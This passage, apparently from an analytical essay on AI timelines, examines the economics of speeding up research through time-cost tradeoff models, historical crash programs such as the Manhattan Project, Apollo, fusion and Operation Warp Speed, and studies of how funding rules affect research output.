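If the Air Force tests up to three designs this way, and finishes the third even if it is poor, the expected cost falls to $80.4 million, less than that of any of the parallel plans, but the expected time rises to 65.7 months. Allowing a fourth design lowers the expected cost to $78.2 million and raises the expected time to about 67 months.

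Building five prototypes at once costs a third more than that cheapest plan and finishes 25 months sooner. That is a good price for cutting the schedule by more than a third. But most of the time saved comes from the first few steps beyond the cheapest plan. Going from four prototypes to five adds 8% to the cost and saves about six weeks.

How much time a crash program can save therefore depends on how hurried the project already is. A university laboratory that tests one idea at a time could speed up a lot with a modest budget increase. The leading AI companies are already in a race and run many experiments at once, so saving each additional month would probably cost them a lot of money.

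### Why the last months cost the most

Nelson's numbers were only an illustration, so Scherer (1966), in *Time-Cost Tradeoffs in Uncertain Empirical Research Projects*, asked whether the same pattern would hold more generally. He imagined a problem with many possible solutions, each unlikely to work. Each attempt costs the same, takes one period and succeeds with the same probability, and a single success is enough. If a project tries n approaches per period, each costs M, and each fails with probability q, the expected cost over T periods is

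E(C) = nM · (1 + qⁿ + q²ⁿ + … + q⁽ᵀ⁻¹⁾ⁿ)

Each term is the cost of one more period, multiplied by the chance that everything before it has failed. In one of Scherer's cases there are 60 approaches, each costing $1,000 with a 5% chance of success, so the chance that at least one works is about 95%. His formulas give these results:

| Approaches tried at a time | Expected number of periods | Expected cost |
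|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19.1 | $19,100 |
| 5 | 4.2 | $21,100 |
| 10 | 2.4 | $23,800 |
| 20 | 1.5 | $29,700 |
| 30 | 1.2 | $36,400 |
| 60 | 1.0 | $60,000 |

Trying ten approaches at a time instead of one cuts the expected time by 88% and raises the cost by only a quarter. Going from ten at a time to all 60 at once cuts the remaining time by a bit more than half but multiplies the cost by two and a half. The extra money goes to approaches that an early success would have made unnecessary.

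Scherer found that cost still rises faster and faster as a project's schedule shortens if some approaches are more promising than others, or if researchers learn from their failures. Learning makes it even more attractive to spread the work out over time, because a team that tries everything at once has no later attempts in which to use what it learned.

He also used simulations to find the most profitable schedule. The total number of approaches and the number of periods could both vary widely without much effect on profit, as long as the project tried the right number of approaches at a time. The right number was higher when success was worth more. For a problem where each attempt has a 1% chance of success, he found in his 2011 paper that trying everything in the first period was clearly less profitable than splitting the attempts over two periods, and that splitting them further added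 little.

These models assume that one success ends the search. Parallel work is worth more when several successes are useful, or when some are far better than others. AI research is probably like this, since a laboratory can often combine several improvements in the same model. Running many experiments at once therefore looks better than it does in Scherer's table.

### When the fastest way is also the cheapest

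Scherer listed some reasons why a faster project might cost less. Teams working at the same time can give one another ideas, some equipment and specialists are worth paying for only above a certain scale, and teams may work harder when they know rivals are trying to solve the same problem. He thought these effects mattered mostly for very slow projects. Projects can rent equipment and hire specialists as consultants, and he suspected that people learn more from earlier attempts than from simultaneous ones. He also noted that when one organization runs all the parallel efforts, its leaders tend to favor the same kind of solution, as the Air Force did with its early designs for missile nose cones.

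General Bernard Schriever, who ran the Air Force's ballistic missile program, insisted at an informal meeting in the early 1960s that there was no trade-off between time and cost, because the fastest approach was also the cheapest. Scherer thought he had overhead in mind. A project pays for its managers, offices and test sites until it finishes, so a slow one pays for them longer.

If the project in Nelson's example also spends $1 million a month on overhead, the cheapest plan is to build three prototypes at once instead of testing designs one at a time. At $5 million a month, the cheapest plan is five prototypes. A sixth would raise the total cost, so even with high overhead, going faster eventually costs more. Schriever may well have been right that a brisk missile program costs less than a slow one, but wrong that the fastest possible program costs the least.

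His own program was expensive. In *The Air Force's Ballistic Missile Program* (1958), he described its aim as "to compress time, to beat the clock". The program hired alternate contractors for the airframe, engines, guidance and nose cone, employed 18,000 scientists and other technical experts, and cost more than $1 billion a year. Nobody built the same missiles more slowly for comparison, so there is no way to know how much the hurry added to the cost.

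Schriever called his practice of pursuing many tasks at once "concurrency". The word later came to mean starting production of a weapon before its tests were complete. *Concurrent Weapons Development and Production* (Glass, 1988), a study for the Congressional Budget Office, covered 14 weapons that the United States developed in the 1970s. For each weapon, it compared how much testing was planned for after production began with how far the program exceeded its planned cost and schedule.

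Overlap explained about 14% of the variation in cost growth and almost none of the variation in delay. The four programs with the most overlap had final unit costs averaging 288% of the original plan, against 193% for the five with the least. These figures include inflation. Much of the difference comes from one program, the Copperhead artillery shell, which reached 527% of its planned cost. The other three high-overlap programs average 208%, which is less than the average for the programs with medium overlap.

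Individual programs that committed to production before testing was complete had mixed results. The Army approved production of the Pershing I missile more than two years before field testing began, and the missile still met its main goals without much extra cost or delay. The Army bought 146 DIVAD anti-aircraft guns before tests raised doubts about whether they worked, and the program ended in 1985.

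Glass measured delay against each program's own plan. A program with a lot of overlap could finish later than planned and still finish sooner than it would have without any. His results are therefore weak evidence of how much time overlap saves. But they suggest that overlap doesn't reliably ruin a program, and that the harm it does varies widely between programs.

### Measured elasticities

Economists measure the trade-off between cost and time with an elasticity, the percentage by which cost rises when a project takes 1% less time. In Nelson's example, the elasticity is about 1.1 between three and four prototypes and about 2.2 between four and five. If the elasticity is 1 at every speed, finishing in half the time doubles the cost. The equation for technical progress gives the same result when λ = 0.5.

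Real elasticities are very hard to measure because nobody runs the same research project twice at different speeds. Comparing different projects doesn't solve the problem, because some are more difficult than others. Williamson, writing on defense purchasing, quotes Peck and Scherer's observation that weapons programs with longer delays tend to have larger cost overruns. A difficult weapon is likely to be both late and expensive, so this pattern doesn't establish Schriever's view that hurrying makes a project cheaper.

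In *The Time-Cost Trade-Off Function, Overlapping Stages, and the Timing Decision*, Mansfield, Rapoport and colleagues (1971) studied the shape of the time-cost curve for 29 product innovations. They looked at what made cost more or less sensitive to time, and compared how long the projects took with how long they should have taken to earn the most profit. That comparison is only as reliable as managers' estimates for schedules their companies never tried.

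Teece (1977), in *Time-Cost Tradeoffs*, estimated how cost changed with completion time for 20 projects where companies set up factories abroad using American technology. Projects cost more when they were finished faster. A given percentage cut in time raised cost by a larger percentage when nobody had commercialized the technology before, when the project was large and when the company was large. Frontier AI has all of these features, which suggests that hurrying it would be unusually expensive. But the sample is small, and moving a known process to a new country is different from inventing one.

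*Time compression (dis)economies* (Hawk and Pacheco-de-Almeida, 2018), a much larger study, found almost the opposite in 459 oil and gas investment projects from 1997 to 2010. It estimated that about 88% of the projects would have cost less if the companies had finished them sooner, and that finishing a month earlier would have saved $6.3 million on average. The other 12% were already so fast that finishing sooner would have cost more.

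The oil and gas study covers construction of familiar kinds of facility, not research, so it doesn't replicate the earlier work. Both results can be right if most oil projects ran slower than their cheapest schedule and the factory projects didn't. The oil and gas companies may have had reasons for going slowly that don't appear in the costs. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that every project already runs efficiently. For AI, the closest equivalent is probably data center construction, where removing a delay could save both time and money. Speeding up research looks more like the problem Nelson and Scherer described.

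This evidence is too weak to support a numerical estimate for AI. The two studies closest to the question cover 49 projects in total, all from half a century ago, and the best data come from an industry that does very little relevant research. I trust the general shape of the curve more than any particular elasticity, mostly because the reasons for that shape are simple and apply to almost any uncertain project.

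### Adding people late

The best-known warning about trying to buy speed is Brooks's law, the claim that adding people to a late software project makes it later. Fred Brooks, who had managed the development of a large operating system at IBM, wrote this in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975) and admitted that it was an oversimplification.

New programmers have to learn the project before they can contribute, and teaching them takes time from the people already doing the work. Larger teams also spend more time coordinating, since ten people can form 45 pairs and 15 people can form 105. Some steps can't start until others are finished, however many people are available.

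Suppose ten engineers have four months of work left, and their manager hires five more. The newcomers contribute nothing for three months, and during that time each takes up half of an experienced engineer's time. The work then takes slightly more than four months. If the original team had 12 months of work left instead, the same hires would let it finish in nine and a half. Brooks's law is mainly about timing, and a manager who adds people early enough can still finish sooner.

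Experience may also be hard to rush. In *The origins of time compression diseconomies*, Srikanth, Anand and Stan (2021) found that fertility clinics in the United Kingdom that gained experience faster had lower success rates, and that the effect was stronger at clinics that mainly treated complex cases. The clinics may have differed in other ways, but the finding fits the common experience that people need time to understand what went wrong before they try again.

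Brooks's law is a problem for the kind of government project that Aschenbrenner predicted, which would start only when private laboratories had nearly built AGI. Most of the engineers it recruited from outside those laboratories would have little time to become useful. Merging existing laboratories would reduce the training needed, since their researchers already know the field.

AI agents may weaken Brooks's law, because a company can start thousands of copies at once, and each can read a project's code and notes much faster than a new employee could. But someone still has to decide what the agents should do and check the results. If that work falls to the same few experienced researchers, adding agents late in a project could cause some of the trouble that Brooks saw with adding programmers.

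## Crash programs that worked and crash programs that did not

The time-cost curve describes projects that would have succeeded eventually. A government that starts a crash program usually doesn't know whether its project is one of these. Some of the best-known programs reached their goals within a few years and others achieved little, and budget size doesn't explain the difference well.

### Seven programs side by side

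Stine compared three American efforts in 2008 dollars. The Manhattan Project cost about $22 billion over five financial years, and Apollo cost about $98 billion over 14. Federal research on energy technology after the 1973 oil embargo cost the most, $118 billion, but over 35 years. It averaged $3 billion a year, compared with $4 billion for the Manhattan Project and $7 billion for Apollo. But from 1975 to 1980, energy research received about $7 billion a year, roughly the same as Apollo's average, in a larger economy.

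The table adds four other cases. Their shares of GDP are rough.

| Program | Peak share of US GDP | Duration | Goal | Customer | State of the science at the start | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | 0.4% | 1942–1946 | Build an atomic bomb | The military | Physicists had known of fission for three years, but nobody had made the fuel in bulk | Bomb in 1945 |
| Apollo | 0.4% | 1960–1973 | Land people on the moon and bring them back | The government | Rockets had reached orbit | Landing in 1969 |
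| Energy research | 0.1% | 1974–2008 | Several, some in conflict | Private buyers | Varied by technology | No single result |
| Synthetic Fuels Corporation | Under 0.1% | 1980–1986 | Make fuel from coal and shale | Private buyers | Engineers had done it for decades | Closed early |
| Magnetic fusion | Under 0.02% | 1950s to now | Build a power station | Electric utilities | Basic physics unsettled | No power station |
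| Operation Warp Speed | 0.08% | 2020–2021 | 300 million vaccine doses by January 2021 | The government | Researchers knew which protein to target | Vaccines in December 2020, fewer doses than planned |
| HIV vaccine research | Under 0.01% | 1980s to now | A vaccine | Public health agencies | Nobody knew which immune response would protect people | No vaccine |

### Apollo's two price tags

Berg and Ho put spending in the Apollo years at 0.8% of GDP, twice Stine's figure, because they counted everything NASA did. Counting all of NASA also doubles the share of the federal budget, from Stine's 2.2% for Apollo alone to about 4.4% in 1966, according to CBS News' *Apollo 11*.

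The right number for the moon program is probably in between. Stine used a table of Apollo costs that Dreier (2019), in *Reconstructing the Cost of the One Giant Leap*, told readers to avoid. The table omits launch sites, buildings, staff salaries and any spending on the Saturn I rocket before 1964, although the rocket first flew in 1961. Dreier used NASA's budget requests instead and arrived at $25.8 billion in the dollars of the time, a third more than Stine's $19.4 billion. If the missing costs were spread over the years in the same way as the costs Stine counted, Apollo peaked at a little over 0.5% of GDP. The Planetary Society's *How much did the Apollo program cost?* points to a similar number, since about three of every five dollars spent on space went to Apollo and related programs, and three-fifths of 0.8% is about 0.5%.

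There is no standard estimate of when people would have reached the moon without Apollo, but NASA's current moon program, Artemis, gives a rough idea of what a slower schedule costs. According to The Planetary Society's *3 charts that show how Artemis compares to Apollo*, the United States spent about $290 billion in 2025 dollars to reach the first Apollo landing and will have spent about $105 billion by the first Artemis landing, planned for 2028. Apollo took eight years from President Kennedy's decision. Artemis would take 11 years from the order that started it, three years longer than Apollo, for nearly two-thirds less money. The comparison is imperfect because Artemis engineers already know that a landing is possible and reuse engines from the Space Shuttle, and because they haven't landed anyone yet.

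Nobody has walked on the moon since December 1972. The Soviet Union abandoned its own attempt in the 1970s, and no company had a commercial reason to go. Without Kennedy's decision, the first landing could easily have come decades later or still not have happened.

### Rival routes to the atomic bomb

The hardest part of the Manhattan Project was making enough fuel for a bomb. Natural uranium is more than 99% uranium-238, and a uranium bomb needs the rare, slightly lighter uranium-235. In May 1942, the project's scientific committee backed several production methods at once because it couldn't tell which would work best, according to the official history reproduced by the Nuclear Museum.

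The institutions behind the methods competed hard for priority. By the autumn, Ernest Lawrence's group at Berkeley was ahead with an electromagnetic method, which used magnets to bend the paths of lighter uranium atoms more sharply than those of heavier ones. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* describes how the committee considered backing only Lawrence's method before others dissuaded it. The Department of Energy's *The Uranium Path to the Bomb, 1942-1944* recounts that General Leslie Groves instead put both the electromagnetic method and gaseous diffusion into production. Gaseous diffusion forces uranium gas through barriers that lighter molecules pass slightly faster. At a third site, reactors made plutonium, a different bomb fuel.

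The plutonium and uranium routes produced their first bombs within about a month of each other, in July and August 1945. In hindsight, one route alone would have given the United States a bomb at nearly the same date, but the committee could not have known which one it could abandon. By 1945 engineers were also combining the uranium methods, passing partly enriched uranium from one plant to the next. Lawrence's method would probably have taken longer by itself.

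Groves could afford to pursue several methods at once because nobody held him to the original estimate, even though the project cost about 15 times as much. An agency that had to justify every increase would probably have dropped some of them.

Leo Szilard complained that officials wasted at least a year, which implies that the bomb could have come at least a year earlier. The best evidence for how much later it would have come at an ordinary pace is from Britain and France, whose postwar bomb projects each took six years. At that pace, an American project begun in 1942 would have finished in 1948. But Britain and France already knew that a bomb would work, so an unhurried American project might have taken longer.

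The project could not have started much earlier. The discovery of fission was "totally unanticipated", according to AIP's *Nuclear Fission, 1938-1942*, and until then physicists had no clear way to get at the energy in atoms.

### A program that lost its customers

Congress created the Synthetic Fuels Corporation in 1980, during the second oil crisis, to support coal and oil shale fuel plants that companies considered too risky to build. It closed in 1986. Stine attributes the failure to cheaper energy, environmental and administrative problems, and the Reagan administration's lack of support. Some critics also thought the large energy projects of the time were too elaborate and had too little connection to research or the market.

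The technology for making fuel from coal was not the main problem. Germany had used it on a large scale during the Second World War, and South Africa opened two big plants in the early 1980s. South Africa faced an oil embargo, so its government kept paying when cheaper oil might have led another country to stop.

Stine stresses the importance of clear goals, which energy research lacked. That research aimed for a variety of fuels, commercial success and a cleaner environment, and progress on one could hinder another. A 2009 bill, the New Manhattan Project for Energy Independence, had seven goals, including cheap biofuel, better buildings and a working fusion reactor. The House rejected it by 256 votes to 172.

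Congress gave the Synthetic Fuels Corporation a clear target, the equivalent of 500,000 barrels of oil a day by 1987 and two million by 1992. That target stopped mattering when the price of oil fell, because drivers and power companies had no reason to pay more for fuel from coal. Having the government as the customer seems to have protected the atomic bomb and moon landing programs better than a clear goal did.

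By 1986, American companies had almost no interest in building such plants on any schedule, so it makes little sense to ask how many years the corporation saved or lost.

### Fusion and the 1976 plan

Fusion, the reaction that powers the Sun, releases energy by joining light atomic nuclei. To use it on Earth, engineers have to keep an extremely hot gas, called a plasma, in place for long enough, often with powerful magnets. Fusion is unusually useful for this question because American officials wrote down in advance how the finishing date would depend on funding.

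In 1976 the Energy Research and Development Administration (ERDA), which then ran the federal fusion program, published *Fusion Power by Magnetic Confinement Program Plan*. The plan separated what politicians controlled (how badly the country needed fusion, how high a priority it had and how much money it got) from what only research could settle. It described five levels of effort, called Logics, and when each might produce a demonstration power plant.

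| Plan | How the program would run | Demonstration plant | Cost from 1978 (1978 dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic I | Steady research at an arbitrary level | Perhaps never | No total |
| Logic II | New projects wait until there is money | Early 21st century | $16.2 billion |
| Logic III | Ample but limited funds | 1998 | $15.5 billion |
| Logic IV | Money is a secondary limit | Early to mid-1990s | $14.8 billion |
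| Logic V | Officials meet every reasonable request at once | About 1990 | $20.1 billion |

Going faster lowers costs up to Logic IV because it saves on overhead. Operations alone cost $10.1 billion under Logic II and $8.3 billion under Logic IV. Going from Logic IV to Logic V adds $5.4 billion, mostly because the program would build many more experimental machines at once. If Logic IV finished in 1993, that is about $1.8 billion for each year saved. General Schriever's belief that the fastest way is the cheapest would have held only up to Logic IV.

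In 1980 Congress passed an act calling for a $20 billion, 20-year effort to build the plant. President Reagan then took office and declared the energy crisis over, and the government never carried out the act. Dean (2004), in *Historical Perspective on the United States Fusion Program*, blames most of the later delay on money. He chaired the committee behind the 1976 plan, so he is not a neutral judge, but funding did fall far short. The plan's Logic III option called for about $746 million in 1990, in 1978 dollars. The actual 1990 budget was $318 million, or roughly $190 million in 1978 dollars, about a quarter of that amount.

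The cuts had little to do with the physics. The Department of Energy (1985) attributed its new priorities to changes in energy and economic circumstances. In 1990 an official committee set a target date of 2025 and asked for the budget to nearly double by 1996. AIP reported that in 1995 another panel still thought 2025 was reasonable if the money was available. Instead, Congress cut the fusion budget from $365 million in 1995 to $225 million in 1997, and the program's advisers dropped the target date.

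This history fits Logic I, the plan that might never produce a power plant. It doesn't prove that Logic III would have produced one in 1998, because nobody tried it, and there are good reasons for doubt. In 1979 Congress's auditors at the GAO judged that fusion was still in basic research, with formidable problems left and perhaps others that nobody had found yet. ERDA's planners also knew that the date depended on more than funding. Under Logic III, they expected the plant in 1995 if experiments went well and in 2005 if they went badly.

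The best evidence on how hard fusion is comes from a project that did get its money. The nuclear weapons program paid for the National Ignition Facility in California, a laser that cost billions of dollars and fires at pellets of fuel. In 2004 Dean expected a pellet to ignite around 2010. Even with steady funding, that didn't happen until December 2022, about 12 years late.

Private investors are now giving fusion the kind of money that the planners wanted. According to *Nuclear fusion's moment of truth* (nuclear-news, 2026), fusion start-ups raised a record $3.8 billion in the first eight months of 2026. Logic III's most expensive year would have cost about $3 billion in today's money. No experiment has yet produced more electricity than its facility uses. *Commonwealth Fusion Systems aims to complete demonstration reactor with $1B funding round* (Trabish, 2026) reports that the company,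 one of the largest start-ups, had finished about 80% of its demonstration reactor by August, but that experts disagreed about when fusion could become a business. If these reactors work within a few years, it will seem more plausible that money was the main thing missing after 1980, though today's builders also have stronger magnets and faster computers.

### Two vaccines, two viruses

Operation Warp Speed, the COVID-19 vaccine program, deliberately copied the Manhattan Project's strategy of pursuing several routes in parallel. It had a budget of about $18 billion and supported six candidates at once, according to Dartmouth's *Accelerating Innovation Based on Pandemic Lessons* (2024). It also paid for factories before trials were complete, which Gross and Sampat count as another similarity to the bomb project. If a vaccine had failed, the government would have lost the money spent on producing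 it.

*Can Operation Warp Speed Serve as a Model for Accelerating Innovations* overstates the program's effect when it credits Warp Speed with cutting the typical ten-year timeline for a new vaccine to ten months, because the COVID-19 vaccine was much easier to develop than a typical one. According to *Pandemics and the English Language*, a single protein on the virus's surface was enough of a target. Researchers already knew that protein's importance from two related viruses, and had spent two to three decades developing the methods used to deliver it. Moderna gave its vaccine to the first volunteer in March 2020, two months before Warp Speed began.

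Few estimates exist of how much time Warp Speed saved. The clearest is in *Operation Warp Speed What a Deal*, an opinion piece that valued having a vaccine in January 2021 instead of June at about $1.8 trillion. The piece assumes this speedup in order to calculate the benefit. Więcek, Johnston and colleagues (2023), in *Vaccines at Velocity*, simulated how many more people in Britain and the United States would have survived if vaccines had arrived 30 to 90 days earlier. Their simulation estimates the value of extra speed, but doesn't show how much of the actual speed came from the program.

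Vaccine development outside the program suggests that Warp Speed brought the first vaccine forward by months at most. Pfizer paid for its own trials, and the American government mainly helped by ordering 100 million doses in advance. China and Russia approved their own vaccines in 2020. Warp Speed probably had a larger effect on the number of doses, since without it companies would have been slower to build factories for vaccines that might fail.

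HIV researchers have had many of the same tools for longer. According to *Post-Immune Antibodies in HIV-1 Infection in the Context of Vaccine Development*, many of the advances that made it possible to develop COVID-19 vaccines so quickly came from HIV research. In 1984 the American health secretary hoped to have an HIV vaccine ready for testing in about two years. In 1997 President Clinton set a goal of developing one within a decade and compared it to Kennedy's goal of landing on the moon. As of early 2026, according to *Synergy of SARS-CoV-2 and HIV-1 Infections in the Human Brain*, there was still no vaccine, and several candidates had failed in large trials.

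Biology explains much of this. Most people recover from COVID-19 (Johnston, Scarlatti and colleagues, 2021, *HIV vaccines*), so researchers could observe a successful immune response and try to imitate it. HIV inserts itself into the DNA of the immune cells it infects, and patients don't clear it. It also mutates very fast. *Progress and Challenges in HIV-1 Vaccine Research* gives a rate of 3.4×10^-5 mutations per letter of genetic code each time the virus copies itself. The code is about 10,000 letters long, so roughly one copy in three contains a new error, and a patient can have millions of variants of the virus's outer protein within a day.

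These differences also affect how much parallel paths help. All six Warp Speed candidates aimed at the same protein, so they were less independent than Nelson's fighter prototypes, but the protein turned out to be the right target. HIV researchers had no target they could trust as much.

Over four decades, funders have probably spent about as much on HIV vaccines as the United States spent on Warp Speed, but never more than about $1 billion in a year. So one could still argue that nobody has tried a real crash program for HIV. I doubt one would have worked, because researchers didn't know what a good vaccine should do, and spending faster would mostly have meant testing more guesses before anyone had learned from the earlier ones.

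### Why the famous programs mislead

People remember crash programs that worked. Gross and Sampat list several efforts whose supporters used the Manhattan Project as a model, including Apollo, the War on Cancer of the 1970s and research on climate change. Apollo is nearly as famous as the bomb, but few people would recommend a new War on Cancer to finish a technology quickly, and even fewer remember Clinton's deadline for an HIV vaccine.

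Politicians also tend to choose goals that look reachable. In April 1961 Kennedy asked for a space program "which promises dramatic results in which we could win". NASA had already studied a moon landing, so it could quickly answer that one was possible. Vannevar Bush had picked his wartime projects in much the same way.

Suppose, for example, that a government starts ten crash programs. Five are for problems that scientists have nearly solved, and each has an 80% chance of success. The other five are for problems that are still far from a solution, and each has a 10% chance. On average, 4.5 programs succeed, four of them on the easier problems. Someone who studies only the successes will find a 100% success rate, when the real rate is 45% overall and 10% for the harder problems. They will also overestimate how much time the programs saved, because scientists would have solved many of the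 easier problems within a few years anyway.

Governments often cut spending when progress is slow, so a project that failed because it was too difficult can look in the records like one that ran out of money. This is a reason to be careful with Dean's account of fusion. The seven cases compared here also have limits, because most are American and people still argue about all of them. Nobody has a complete list of crash programs that includes the ones officials quietly cancelled.

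### Money, organization and difficulty

Warp Speed's peak share of GDP was about the same as energy research's and about a fifth of the Manhattan Project's or Apollo's. Large budgets don't guarantee success, and a small one can be enough when the problem is nearly solved. But a program with very little money may never finish, as the 1976 planners predicted for fusion.

The effect of organization is harder to separate from other factors. The bomb project and Warp Speed both pursued several routes at once, hired private contractors and started production early, but nobody ran a similar program for the same technology without those methods. Warp Speed would be better evidence of the effect of organization if there had been an equally well-run HIV program to compare it with. The Synthetic Fuels Corporation's administrative problems may have hurt it, but the falling price of oil would probably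 have ended it anyway.

Difficulty explains better than anything else why the COVID-19 vaccine effort succeeded and the HIV vaccine effort did not. It was also easy to underestimate, since officials had expert advice and were still far too optimistic about fusion in 1976 and an HIV vaccine in 1984.

The time a program saves also depends on who else would have done the work. Apollo may have brought a landing forward by decades, because nobody else wanted to pay for one. Warp Speed probably saved months on the first vaccine, because companies and other governments were already racing to make it. Frontier AI is closer to Warp Speed, since companies are already spending hundreds of billions of dollars a year on it. A government crash program for AI would therefore probably save much less time than Apollo did, even if officials ran it just as well.

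## Measured effects of funding rules on research output

Famous crash programs differed in both their technical problems and their managers, so it is hard to tell from them how much management matters. Economists have found cleaner comparisons in ordinary research funding, where one funder gives scientists more freedom than another, or an agency pays one firm and turns down a nearly identical one. Some of the effects they found are large, but they mostly counted papers, patents or jobs, whereas a timeline forecast depends on how soon someone will reach a fixed goal.

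### Output and speed

Research output is how much researchers produce in a given period, and speed is how soon they reach a particular goal. Higher output sometimes means higher speed, since a laboratory that gets 39% more useful results each year needs 28% less time to reach the same number. But a laboratory can publish twice as many papers without getting any closer to the one result it needs, especially if that result depends on a slow step that can't be split up and done in parallel.

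To measure directly how funding rules affect the speed of research, a funder would have to give many similar teams the same problem under different rules and record when each solved it. Funders have little reason to pay for the same answer many times, so most economists have instead looked at what scientists or firms produced over periods of five to 30 years, and sometimes at its quality.

### Longer funding and freedom to fail

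In 1980 the biologist Mario Capecchi asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of American medical research, to fund three projects. The reviewers liked two but told him to drop the third, a method for changing chosen genes in mammalian cells. Capecchi took the money and put nearly all his effort into the third project, though he would have lost his NIH funding if it had failed. He needed up to four years to get strong evidence that the method worked, and the method won him a share of the Nobel Prize in 2007.

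In *Incentives and Creativity* (2009), Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso asked whether scientists take more risks when their funder tolerates failure. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a large private funder, supports people instead of projects, usually for five years at a time. It judges the first term leniently, and if it drops someone, it keeps paying for two more years. A typical NIH grant lasted three to five years and paid for a specified project, and the NIH was much less forgiving at renewal.

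Azoulay and his colleagues compared 73 scientists whom Hughes appointed between 1993 and 1995 with 393 biologists who had won prestigious prizes early in their careers but depended mainly on NIH grants. They gave more weight to the prize winners who most resembled the Hughes scientists, then measured how much each group's output changed.

The Hughes scientists published 39% more papers than they would have otherwise, and 97% more papers that ranked in the top 1% by citations. They also published 35% more papers that did worse than anything they had written before their appointment. These extra failures make it less likely that Hughes had simply picked scientists who were about to succeed anyway, though its judges may have been good at spotting people ready to try something new.

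The bigger doubt is about money, because Hughes gave its scientists generous budgets, and Azoulay and colleagues acknowledged that the Hughes scientists published no more papers per dollar than NIH scientists. Really good ideas may be so scarce that extra money seldom produces more of them, in which case papers per dollar is a poor measure, but the 97% still can't all be credited to better rules. Franzoni and Veugelers (2025) add in their review, *Funding Breakthrough Research*, that the result could also come from how Hughes selects people or from its not asking for preliminary results.

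The timing of the effect matters most for forecasts. The two groups published at about the same rate for the first three years, and the Hughes scientists pulled ahead only four or five years after their appointment. Suppose a laboratory is equally likely to make a discovery in any month and would take ten years on average to make it. If new rules double that monthly chance after four years, the average wait falls to about six years and eight months. If the discovery would have taken only two years on average, the same rules save about seven weeks.

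Several forecasters now expect AI to surpass the best human AI researchers in 2027. A reform that takes four years to work could hardly affect that date. The delay might be shorter in AI, where experiments are usually quicker than in biology, but researchers in any field need time to start new projects and find out which ones work.

### Grants for firms that lack cash

The Department of Energy gives small firms research grants in two stages, first about $150,000 and then $1 million for those that apply again. *Financing Innovation* (Howell 2017) uses the department's rankings of applicants to measure the grants' effects. Firms just above the cutoff for a grant should be very similar to firms just below it, so a large difference between them afterwards probably comes from the grant.

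In an earlier draft, Howell's *Financing Constraints as Barriers to Innovation* (2014), the first grant roughly doubled a firm's chance of later getting venture capital, from 10% to 19%. It also increased patents and revenue. The second grant, nearly seven times as large, had no measurable effect except a small increase in patents, according to *Mechanisms and Impacts of Innovation Policy*, Howell's summary of her research published by NBER.

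She blames some of the second grant's failure on its rules. Firms could not change their business strategy, and investors could not own more than half of a firm. Nearly 40% of the first-stage winners never applied for the second grant, and many of these had already raised venture capital. The applicants for the $1 million therefore did not include many of the firms investors liked best.

Howell concludes that a program's design matters more than the amount of funding. Her evidence supports this for small grants, but the first grant seems to have worked mainly because the firms needed cash. Its effects were larger for firms that had more trouble raising money. Among larger firms that won many awards, government money seems to have replaced private investment they would have received anyway. Leading AI companies are more like these larger firms, so a government grant might add little to what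 they spend.

### How tightly to specify the work

The Air Force runs a similar program for small firms. It used to name the exact product it wanted, such as a replacement for the silver paint on advanced aircraft. After 2018 it also ran open competitions, in which firms could propose anything they thought the Air Force would need. *Opening Up Military Innovation* (Howell, Rathje and colleagues, 2025) compared winners and losers in both kinds of competition.

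Winning an open competition made a firm more likely to attract venture capital, get patents and have the military adopt its technology. Winning a conventional competition did not measurably improve any of these outcomes, even in the years before the open competitions began, but it did tie firms more closely to the grant program.

Some of the difference arose because open competitions attracted younger firms with fewer defense contracts. But firms that entered both kinds of competition also gained more from the open awards, and conventional topics worked better when the Air Force described them more loosely. Openness therefore also seems to have helped the same firms do better.

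Of these studies, this one comes closest to testing how a government should manage a technical project, and it supports Vannevar Bush's wartime practice of giving scientists a problem without telling them how to solve it. It is weaker evidence about a crash program, where the government already knows what it wants and needs it built quickly, because an open competition is a good way to find out what is worth building. However, military adoption at least partly measures whether the Air Force got what it asked for, and detailed specifications didn't increase adoption either.

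The source of the money can matter too. Howell, Babina, He and others also studied what happened at 22 American universities when federal funding fell. Affected researchers were nearly half as likely to found a high-tech company and twice as likely to become inventors on a patent. They also published less, especially basic research. Many had moved to private funders, who wanted to own the results. Measured by patents alone, these researchers would wrongly appear more productive after the cuts.

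### The ARPA model

DARPA, the Defense Department's research agency, supports risky projects, often by paying for several competing approaches and giving more money to those that meet early targets. Congress and several foreign governments have set up agencies modeled on it. The American one for energy, ARPA-E, began making grants after the 2009 financial crisis.

In *Patenting and business outcomes for cleantech startups*, Goldstein, Doblinger and colleagues (2020) compared 25 startups that ARPA-E funded in 2010 with rejected applicants, startups in a related government program and other clean energy startups. The ARPA-E firms later filed patents at about twice the rate of similar firms, according to the University of Cambridge, where one of the researchers worked. They also did better in business than the rejected applicants, but no better than other clean energy startups that started with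 similar patents and private funding.

Twenty-five firms are a small sample, and ARPA-E chose them because its staff thought they were promising. The study also can't separate the effect of the agency's way of working from that of its money. Goldstein thinks ARPA-E helped firms with riskier technologies catch up with firms that had chosen safer ones. If so, the agency influenced what people tried, but 10 to 15 years after the firms were founded, it had not brought those technologies to market noticeably sooner.

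Franzoni and Veugelers think funding in stages suits projects that can start small and test their ideas quickly, and that such projects are unusual in the natural sciences. AI research is well suited to staged funding, and AI companies already try a method on small training runs before a large one. An AI agency that copied DARPA would therefore give them little they don't already have.

### What the war and the space race left behind

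Economists have also measured the economic effects of two famous government programs decades later. Gross and Sampat's *America, Jump-started* (2023) compares places and technologies that received a lot of money from the wartime Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD) with those that received less. The places that received more were already more inventive before the war. But Gross said in an interview for the American Economic Association's *The roots of US innovation clusters* (2024) that they had not been growing any faster, so he and Sampat looked for a change in the trend.

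The main example is Middlesex County, Massachusetts, home of the wartime radar laboratory. Its yearly patents roughly doubled during the war and then fell back to their earlier level. After that they began to grow, while patenting in the rest of the state stayed fairly flat.

According to the summary in ITIF's *Fact of the Week* (2023), for each doubling of the share of a local industry's patents that the OSRD had funded, the number of patents in 1970 was about 30% higher. Employment in high-tech manufacturing in 1980 was more than twice as high. Some of this growth could have moved from other parts of the country. But American patenting as a whole also grew more than 50% faster than in Britain or France by 1970, compared with prewar levels, according to Axios' *The long-term gains of Big Science* (2020). This comparison probably overstates the OSRD's effect, because the war did far more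 damage to Britain and France.

These are effects on long-term growth. The radar laboratory's wartime contribution was getting working sets to the armed forces quickly, and a count of patents in 1970 doesn't measure how many months the laboratory saved.

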